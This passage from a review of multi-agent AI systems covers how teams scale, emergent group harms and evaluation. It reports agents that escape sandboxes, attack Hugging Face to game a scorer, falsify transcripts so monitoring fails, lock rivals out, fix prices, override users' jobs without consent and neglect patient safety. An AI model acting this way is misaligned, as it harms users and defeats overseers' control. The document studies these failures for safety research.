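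Much larger teams have succeeded at some tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Forty-five agents received the same prompt and shared a forum, and each had its own virtual machine. Nobody assigned them roles or places to search. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and genuine.

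With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a different section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the team and about 310,000 for the independent agents. The team kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of the decline that growing coordination overhead would produce, although the number of agents also stayed the same.

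The comparison favours the team because the two groups searched different places. The independent agents had to stay within the core directories, while about half of the flaws the team found were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from being free to search where flaws were easiest to find, and independent agents could have been given the same freedom.

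Coordination may still have contributed. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so each found some the other missed. The model also mattered, since a team running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down, in finite time. The paper includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and that formal verification took another 17. If all the agents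 were active throughout, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

Amdahl's law makes such a team look wasteful. For 10,000 agents to achieve even half of the ideal speed-up, no more than about 0.01 per cent of the work could be sequential. But a search for a proof isn't a fixed amount of work that a team has to complete. It needs only one successful attempt. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

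1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 5,000, one attempt almost always fails, but 10,000 attempts have an 86 per cent chance of producing at least one proof.

The number of agents alone doesn't show how much they gained from working together, because these figures would be the same whether ten thousand agents built on one another's lemmas or worked separately. The run shows that a team of this size can solve a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years, but it doesn't show that a team of 1,000 would have failed.

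### Whether divisible work and cheap checking make the difference

In both successes, agents could divide the work and check the results. Checking is especially important in a search, as the formula for independent attempts shows. If q is 1 in 5,000, about two of the 10,000 attempts would be correct. A majority vote would discard them, but a reliable proof checker would find them. A checker that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of failed attempts would also pass about 100 wrong proofs.

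The smaller experiments suggest that whether a task can be divided matters more than whether the work is checked. On the financial tasks, independent teams gained 57 per cent without any checking, and centralised teams gained 81 per cent with it. On the planning tasks, which agents could hardly divide, even the centralised teams did only half as well as a single agent.

The two properties together still aren't sufficient. In the parallel programming tasks that Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues used, 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent, each with its own tests, yet the teams that chose their own work lost most of the possible speed-up. This may be because each subtask was small. Negotiating over a short function takes almost as long as writing it. In the search for flaws, each agent used about 600,000 tokens on average, so even a long exchange on the forum would be a small share of the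 total.

Anthropic's joint coding experiment, part of the same research as the flaw search, tests the explanation on work that is hard to divide. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent again had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. To add code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that the team could merge into the game.

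Coordination got worse in larger teams, as the explanation predicts. Teams of 80 agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests than teams of 10, and the drop was steepest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed only a few, because many of the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Assigning roles or naming one agent as chief executive made little difference. This is evidence against fixed roles as a general remedy, although the experiment didn't limit which agents could message each other.

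But the newer models merged most of their changes on the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by avoiding shared work. Most of their agents kept to files they had written themselves, which in effect divided a task that looked indivisible. Claude Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also working on shared files. How far a team can divide a task therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

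Every team's game was still poor, with a confusing interface and a steep learning curve. A test can show whether code runs, but these teams had no similarly easy way to find out whether a game was enjoyable. This fits the second half of the explanation, that teams need to be able to check their work easily. But the games may have been poor simply because current models, as Anthropic notes, have poor taste in games and need a good deal of human direction. The smallest team had ten agents, so the experiment can't show whether one agent working alone would have made a better game.

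## Harmful behaviour that appears only in groups

A group of agents can do harm even if each agent behaves acceptably alone. An action may be harmless until many agents take it at once, or an agent may act differently because others are present. Researchers have studied these effects in groups of 3 to 52 language-model agents, and an incident in July 2026 involved more than a thousand.

### Making the same choice at once

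Agents that run the same model can make the same choice without copying one another. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared coding project, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. The same tendency can overload a shared system. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested capacity 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

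*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of failure as a tragedy of the commons, in which each agent gains by using more of a shared resource, but together they exhaust it. The agents may overlook the need to conserve the resource unless their instructions mention it.

But agents also crowd together when it is against their own interest, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. In one test, nine jobs remained for the final round, when server A could handle six and server B two. If m agents chose A and the rest chose B, the number of completed jobs was

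C(m) = min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)

A group of nine agents can finish at most eight jobs, which happens if six or seven of them choose A. The researchers showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. In all 24 groups that were told a recovered server would stay available, all nine agents, running Claude Haiku 5.5, then chose A, and only six jobs finished. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success at A, but any one agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed.

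The agents could have done better even without exchanging messages. If each had independently picked A with a probability of 7/9, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. Identical agents can therefore share a resource fairly well if their policy involves chance, but not if it is deterministic.

All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left capacity unused after receiving the shared record. The researchers then gave the agents numbers without explaining what the numbers were for. In groups running GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents with different numbers spread across the servers and completed more jobs than agents with identical ones. The numbers work like the labels that let the two robots at the narrow gap take different roles.

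### Agreeing on prices

A seller can't collude by itself, so testing one agent alone would not reveal a tendency to fix prices. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

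Economic theory explains how collusion can last without messages. Suppose n sellers split the market equally at a high price, and if one undercuts the others, they all sell at cost from then on. A seller that keeps to the high price earns 1/n of the total profit in every round, while one that undercuts earns nearly all of it once. With a discount factor of γ, keeping to the high price pays if

(1/n) / (1 − γ) ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1 − 1/n

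In this model, collusion becomes harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows, because each gets a smaller share of the profit. The threshold rises from 0.67 for three sellers to 0.88 for eight and 0.99 for a hundred. Anthropic did not report whether its larger groups colluded less.

### Facts that stay with one agent

A group can also reach a wrong decision even when its members together hold all the facts they need. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts showed that the other option was better.

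Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85 per cent of 400 runs. Groups running the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups went wrong because they failed to share or use their information, not because they failed to understand it.

Telling agents to trust one another more could cause the opposite mistake of believing false reports. In a separate test, one agent made decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. An agent needs to believe a lone teammate who has a decisive fact but doubt a source that others contradict.

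### Escalation between agents with incompatible instructions

In its conflict experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each task would have been routine for an agent working alone, but the three agents could not all succeed.

With every model tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing work and disguised their own programs as another agent's. Many runs ended when one agent locked out the others.

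The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language to keep, and one of them looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions, although nobody had authorised the contest.

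### When nobody is responsible for the whole

People in a crowd are less likely to help in an emergency because each person can leave the helping to somebody else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar pattern in teams whose members all ran the same Claude model.

In the main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating t of the 100 test patients brought the average cost to $(500 + 35t) per patient. The budget covered at most 14 treatments, but 28 patients had sepsis, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which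 one to sacrifice.

The experiment compared a single agent doing the whole task with a team in which a manager divided it among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the team caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent did, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

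The researchers used Sonnet 4.6 to check the records of each run for whether any agent had tested the finished program, whether any had noticed the harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents noticed a problem but left it alone because it was outside their assigned part. The table shows how much several changes improved on the original team across the five models, before and after statistically adjusting for these three behaviours.

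| Change | Gain in cases caught | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Named safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points | 12 points |

The adjustment removes most of the single agent's advantage, as we would expect if diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. But Sonnet 4.6 had each run's final result when it checked the records, which could have made it more likely to find neglect in runs that ended badly. The researchers tried to limit this bias by requiring the model to quote evidence from the records.

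The manager made one of the coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and authorised to change any file. The specification, by contrast, hardly affected testing or repairs, and the researchers infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Each measure alone helped with some models but not all, and only the combination reliably brought teams back to the level of single agents.

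The researchers had coders review one another's work, gave each coder a reviewer and had the manager review everything, but none of this reliably closed the gap, even when they told reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager did not reliably close it either. Group chat helped somewhat with the newer models.

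The results were less clear for a second program, which recommended news articles and had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The combined remedy again worked best, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tests, teams of 11 or 12 wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects. Opus 4.1 teams with an added independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

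### A separate agent for each user

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but drew on the same limited resource. It compared a team of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. The table shows Opus 5's results when team members could message one another, with 100 per cent as the best possible score.

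| Shared resource | Agents in the team | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for running a model | 4–16 | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for merging code | 4 | 81% | 92% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 17–52 | 70.5% | 84.3% |

A fourth test involved group meals and bookings for 4 to 16 users. One user made a specific request, sometimes for a medical reason, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The coordinator has an advantage in all these tests because it receives every request in one conversation.

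With the shared budget, a smaller share of agents acted in larger teams. For Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, or from about 2.6 agents per team to 1.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent, though the number of active agents per team rose from about 3.3 to 4. The teams of different sizes worked on different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole change.

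A good group result can also hide harm to individual users. About four to seven times per run, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the budget went to more valuable work. Opus 5 agents never interfered in this way.

No single fix worked everywhere. For the shared budget, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved teams of every size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. For the merge queue, once Opus 5 agents knew the order of priorities, they did about as well without a lead as with one.

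In the clinic, direct instructions were enough. The researchers told agents to give urgent patients a same-day appointment rather than an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent with Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent with Sonnet 5. Both were well above the coordinator's.

Group orders failed for a different reason. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but it often checked out before the message reached its context. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded. When they reran the orders without changes, 46 per cent succeeded, and when they let only a lead agent check out, 47 per cent did.

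### Incidents on real systems

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, analyses three real cases. The largest began with a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents bypassed the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

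Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

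Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. The group let them keep notes, build on one another's discoveries and divide the work. One agent, the designated successor to the agent that started the board, organised hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

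Agents also weakened each other's restraint. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent paused because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised. It continued after another agent, which had no authority to approve the step, posted a message telling it to go ahead. But some agents refused to take part after reading the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because they had misunderstood how the scorer worked.

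The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests in July 2026. Simon Willison's Weblog quotes its finding of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 test attempts. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. According to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The group thus gave agents access to work and identities from other runs.

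In the third case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people supplied the harmful goal. A hacking group had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and passed these to other Claude agents. Splitting the campaign helped it get past safeguards that would have been more likely to stop an agent given the whole plan.

### The argument for catastrophic risk

The harms shown in *Worse Together* are lost bookings and wasted budgets, far short of catastrophe. But Paliskara and colleagues argue that miscoordination and conflict between agents carry some risk of catastrophe, citing *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the ways groups of agents can fail. Anderson thinks a sudden failure by many agents at a leading AI company could be existential. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the METR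 investigators published on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that may be the last.

Extrapolating from the observed cases to catastrophe depends on several premises, including that harm grows with the number of agents. Theory gives good reasons to expect this if harmful behaviour spreads. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting it. The table compares the average number of misbehaving agents if no others follow and if all of them do.

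| Agents | Nobody follows | Everyone follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 6,321 |

The average grows in proportion to the group's size if nobody follows, but at first with the square of that size if everyone does. This is because a larger group is more likely to contain an agent that starts, and it also contains more agents to follow that one.

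The Hugging Face incident falls between these extremes. About 58 per cent of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents on the board were therefore more inclined to misbehave than the average agent, so the incident can't show how far the behaviour would spread through a typical group.

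Controlled experiments have hardly tested this premise, and none compared the harm done by ten agents with the harm done by a thousand. Anthropic's conflict experiment always used three agents, its hidden-fact groups had four, and the basic software team in *Aligning AI Teams* had nine. The shared-budget experiment directly compared teams of 4, 8 and 16 agents, and the larger teams did worse mainly because they left work undone. Idle agents waste a budget, but they would also be less dangerous in an attack.

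### Wider permissions

Another premise is that agents do more harm when they have more access. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that greater autonomy and access can turn small mistakes into irreversible actions. This is plausible, since the agents in the conflict experiment could lock one another out only because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. But Anthropic did not repeat the experiment with fewer rights, so it's unclear how much of the conflict would have remained.

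The tests that did restrict agents had mixed results. Removing the private channel didn't stop price matching, and letting only a lead place group orders made almost no difference. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they could not message one another directly, compared with 70 per cent when they could. Wider authority can also prevent harm, as it did when the safety lead could change any file.

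Permissions set by a designer may not limit agents that can get round them. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents used access it had not given them. Cotra told Axios that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if that is the only defence, because later agents will be better at finding gaps (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). The agents' instructions and the software around them also matter. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that using the safeguards and system prompt of its public ChatGPT product could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

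### Intervening in time

The argument also assumes that people will intervene too late, as they did in the July incident. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who responded to a security incident in early July didn't know how significant the board was. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and the agents had set up another by 8 July. An alert on 19 July led to the discovery of the attack, which had reached Hugging Face more than a week earlier.

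A separate group of OpenAI agents went unnoticed for longer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that they made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, and that nobody outside the company detected the activity until late August. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) describes the result as a bulletin board for other agents.

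Harmful behaviour that is detected late might still have been stopped earlier. OpenAI was not monitoring agents' reasoning during the July tests. When the company later applied its current monitoring to the records, it found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, it ran this test in hindsight, on a case it had already studied closely. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Monitoring becomes less reliable if agents can alter the records it depends on.

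### Bigger goals and better models

A catastrophe would probably also require the group to pursue a more ambitious goal than passing a test. Anderson argues that groups will tend towards such goals because an agent with a large aim has more reason to recruit others, and because persistent groups are the ones that survive attempts to remove them. Anderson acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. The July agents rebuilt their message board after losing it, but they remained focused on their test scores.

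More capable models sometimes cooperate much better. Mythos 5 made peace in nearly all of its conflicts and was the only model whose groups usually found the right answer when each member held different facts. But these improvements don't carry over reliably to other situations. Mythos Preview had the largest safety gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news recommender. Mythos 5 was also the model that pressured the open-source maintainer.

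## Evaluating a team too large to test exhaustively

Testing each agent alone can't reveal a harmful interaction between two agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Testing a small team can reveal such interactions, but it may take very many runs because a small team contains so few pairs of agents.

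### One chance in a million

Imagine that each pair of agents has one chance in a million of a harmful interaction per run, independently of every other pair. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of at least one harmful interaction in a run is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(n(n − 1)/2)

| Agents | Pairs | Runs with a failure | Chance of seeing a failure in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.005% | 1.3% |
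| 100 | 4,950 | 0.5% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 39% | Almost 100% |

An engineer who ran the ten-agent team 300 times would most likely see no failures. But even if the team failed in 1 per cent of runs, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs. The engineer can therefore conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In general, m runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/m on the failure rate, a rule that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials in which no patient had the suspected side effect.

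The engineer can infer very little about the larger team from this limit. If ten agents failed in 1 per cent of runs because of harmful pairs, 1,000 such agents would fail in practically every run. The engineer would need about 3.3 million ten-agent runs without a failure to show that 1,000 agents fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Three hundred runs of the full team without a failure would show the same thing with about a hundredth of the computation, if each agent needs the same computation per run in either team.

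The calculation also assumes that harm comes from pairs. The table shows what would happen with other causes if the ten-agent team had the same failure rate in each case.

| Cause of failure | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 0.0045% | 0.45% |
| Any pair | 0.0045% | 39% |
| Any group of three | 0.0045% | Almost 100% |

The failure rate of the ten-agent team doesn't distinguish between these cases. An engineer would have to find out what caused the failures, or test several team sizes and see how fast the rate rises.

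Independence matters too. If copies of one model tend to go wrong together, the harmful interactions are concentrated in fewer runs.

### When a small team is enough

For some systems, checking a small team is enough to determine how every larger team will behave. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) uses model checking, in which a program examines every state a system can reach instead of sampling runs. If each robot has ten possible states, 15 robots have 10¹⁵ combinations, roughly the most that the best checkers could handle at the time.

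They therefore look for a cutoff, a team size such that if a property holds for a team of that size, it also holds for every larger team. One such property is that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the target area. Their method applies to identical agents that have a finite number of states and either act one at a time or all perform the same action together.

No method can answer this question for every system, because the general problem is undecidable. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) instead studies how to decide whether a particular system has a cutoff. A language-model agent has too many possible contexts to check exhaustively, so engineers have to rely on tests.

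### What to vary in a test

A sound test varies at least five things.

| What to vary | Reason |
|---|---|
| Team size | Failures can become more common faster than the team grows |
| Random seed | The box-pushing robots developed different leaders when only the seed changed |
| Mix of agents | Copies of one model can share a mistake, and a stronger model can steer a mixed group |
| Permissions | A new tool or wider access gives an agent new ways to fail |
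| Communication | Messages can spread useful facts, but also errors |

For a team trained by reinforcement learning, the engineer has to repeat the training with different seeds as well as the runs.

Changing one factor at a time can miss how factors interact. Paliskara and colleagues found that in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, but GPT-5.6 Terra teams did slightly worse. Testing communication with only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

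The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. Four team sizes, three mixes of agents, three sets of permissions and three ways of communicating give 108 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 32,400 runs. Reid and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which testers deliberately create difficult conditions instead of waiting for rare failures. They might add a malfunctioning agent, withhold a fact, interrupt a tool or give two agents contradictory goals. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in normal use.

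The agents should otherwise be configured as they will be in deployment. Reid and colleagues also suggest rewording prompts without changing their meaning, because small differences can change a team's behaviour.

### What an average score can hide

Two teams can have the same average reward even if only one of them sometimes deadlocks. If, over 100 runs, one team scores 95 every time and another scores 100 in 95 runs but deadlocks and scores zero in the other five, both average 95. Recording the lowest score and the number of unfinished runs would distinguish them.

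An average can also hide agents that have stopped working. In the clinic tests without direct messages, GPT-5.6 Terra agents sometimes gave empty replies, and the test software removed any agent that did so five times in a row, which happened in 118 of 120 runs. Calls from at least 63 urgent patients then went unanswered, and none of these patients got an appointment in time. Yet the team's overall success rate was only about 3 points lower than when the agents could message one another and dropped out less often. The removal rule caused part of this failure, so evaluators need to check the test system as well as the agents.

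Unequal results for different users are another problem. For the shared computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues measured equality with the Jain index:

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²))

Here xᵢ is how much user i achieved. If four users each achieve 50, J is 1. If two achieve 100 and the other two achieve nothing, the average is still 50 but J is 0.5. Teams running Opus 5 spread results more evenly than teams running Sonnet 5 or the GPT models.

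The index becomes less sensitive to any one member as the group grows. If one of four users gets nothing and the rest get equal amounts, J is 0.75, but if this happens to one user in a hundred, J is 0.99. Evaluators of a large team should therefore also report how many users got nothing. The same formula can measure how evenly agents share the work.

Some harmful behaviour doesn't appear in outcome scores. In the group orders and bookings, an agent made at least one baseless claim about a person in 58 per cent of Opus 5 team runs and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5 team runs. Claude Opus 5 judged whether claims were baseless, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. Reid and colleagues recommend such a check whenever a language model is the judge, and again whenever the team or the judge changes.

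### Which sizes the benchmarks cover

Besides the environments described at the start, the table includes those from the comparison by Geng and colleagues and the three parts of MAMUBench, the benchmark that Paliskara and colleagues built from their tests.

| Benchmark | Agents | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Particle environments (simple movement tasks) | 2–11 | Choose from a list of moves or a continuous range |
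| SMAC-Exp (StarCraft with exploration) | 5–15 | Take basic actions or target an enemy or a building |
| SUMO (traffic signals) | 2–100 | Change a signal |
| MAMUBench, shared budget | 4–16 | Use eight job-control tools, shell commands and messages |
| MAMUBench, group orders and bookings | 4–16 | Edit a shared order or booking and send messages |
| MAMUBench, clinic | 17–52 | Change a calendar, write notes and send messages |

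The largest benchmark Geng and colleagues list is CityFlow, a traffic control benchmark with 2,510 signals, but they list none between 100 and 2,510 agents. Studies have trained teams in this range on their own tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. Even within one benchmark, researchers often choose different scenarios or measures. Geng and colleagues reviewed work published up to 2024, so their list may not include newer benchmarks.

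Few benchmarks vary the number of actions separately from the number of agents. In StarCraft combat, adding units to both sides adds agents and also gives each agent more actions, because it has more targets to attack. A lower score could therefore come from either increase or both.

Unlike most benchmarks, MAMUBench gives each agent a different user to serve. It has 74 scenarios, but teams of different sizes work on different ones, so it can't isolate the effect of team size. Running every scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would require 300 runs per scenario, or about a trillion tokens in total.

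Other tests of language-model agents are smaller or repeat each task less often. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. *MAC-Bench* (2026) compares a single agent with four multi-agent systems on 48 business and software tasks with dependencies and shared resources. It runs each system only once per task with each of two models, so even a system that completed all 48 tasks with one model could have a true failure rate of about 6 per cent.

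None of these language-model benchmarks uses more than 52 agents. Anthropic's joint coding experiment used up to 80, but roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in the July 2026 incident, and OpenAI used 10,000 to search for its Navier–Stokes proof. Both were single events, so they don't show how often teams of those sizes succeed or fail.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

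Evaluators can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure before they observe it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful output, even if the model usually responds safely. It then extrapolates from the ten riskiest prompts.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing harm, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

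Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 per cent of cases and too low in 34 per cent.

These tests used single models, and the method assumes that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test. In a team, one agent's output becomes another's prompt, so adding agents can produce kinds of prompt that never occurred in the smaller team. The forecast would not account for them.

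### Cheap stand-ins for language-model agents

Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicted success rates poorly on a new benchmark, so engineers need other ways to extrapolate. Itkin replaces each language-model agent with a surrogate, a simple formula with 2 to 12 parameters, and fits it to a few hundred or a few thousand of the language model's decisions. A laptop can then simulate a group of any size.

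The main test was EconAgent, a simulated economy in which households controlled by language models decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Six thousand decisions from a DeepSeek model cost $0.67.

Before fitting the surrogates, Itkin checks whether the outcome depends on the agents' behaviour at all. EconAgent's published results include a correlation of −0.918 between unemployment and economic output. Households that flip a coin to decide whether to work produce an even stronger correlation, −0.998, because output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many households work. So reproducing the published figure would not validate the surrogates.

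The correlation between unemployment and wage inflation, −0.619 in the published results, is a better test because it depends on behaviour. Surrogates fitted to one DeepSeek model gave −0.665 when the prompt asked the model to reason, but those fitted to related models gave −0.78 and −0.84. The method reproduced the negative correlation, but the exact value depended on the model and the prompt.

Itkin also predicts when the error will shrink as the group grows. If every agent sees the same signal, the error falls as 1/√n, as in a mean-field model. But if each agent misreads the signal slightly, part of the error can remain. For example, suppose an agent responds to a signal x with x². The true signal is 0.5, but half the agents read it as 0.4 and half as 0.6. Their average response is (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26 however many agents there are, whereas a surrogate that uses the true signal predicts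 0.25.

In the simulated economy, the error for decisions about work stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents, while the error for spending kept falling. Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of decisions from models made by five companies, and the three main predictions held for 12 of the sets.

The populations of 3,200, however, consisted of surrogates, not language-model agents. The test therefore shows whether a simple average can predict a large population that follows the fitted formulas, but not whether real agents would follow those formulas in a group of that size. GPT-4o, for instance, follows a weak majority less reliably as the list of other agents' choices grows, so a surrogate fitted only to small groups would miss GPT-4o's critical group size.

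Errors can also build up over time. If each step adds a new error of the same size and shrinks existing errors by 10 per cent, the total never exceeds ten times the error added in one step. If each step instead enlarges existing errors by 10 per cent, the total after 50 steps can be more than 1,100 times the error added in one step.

The surrogates also failed to reproduce the frequent extreme price changes in TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, although they followed trends and copied other traders as the language models did. The extreme changes appeared only when Itkin increased how strongly trades moved prices, a feature of the market that could not be inferred from the agents' decisions. Surrogates are also unsuited to the one-in-a-million interaction, because a few thousand decisions would almost certainly not include one.

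### Scaling relations from simulated swarms

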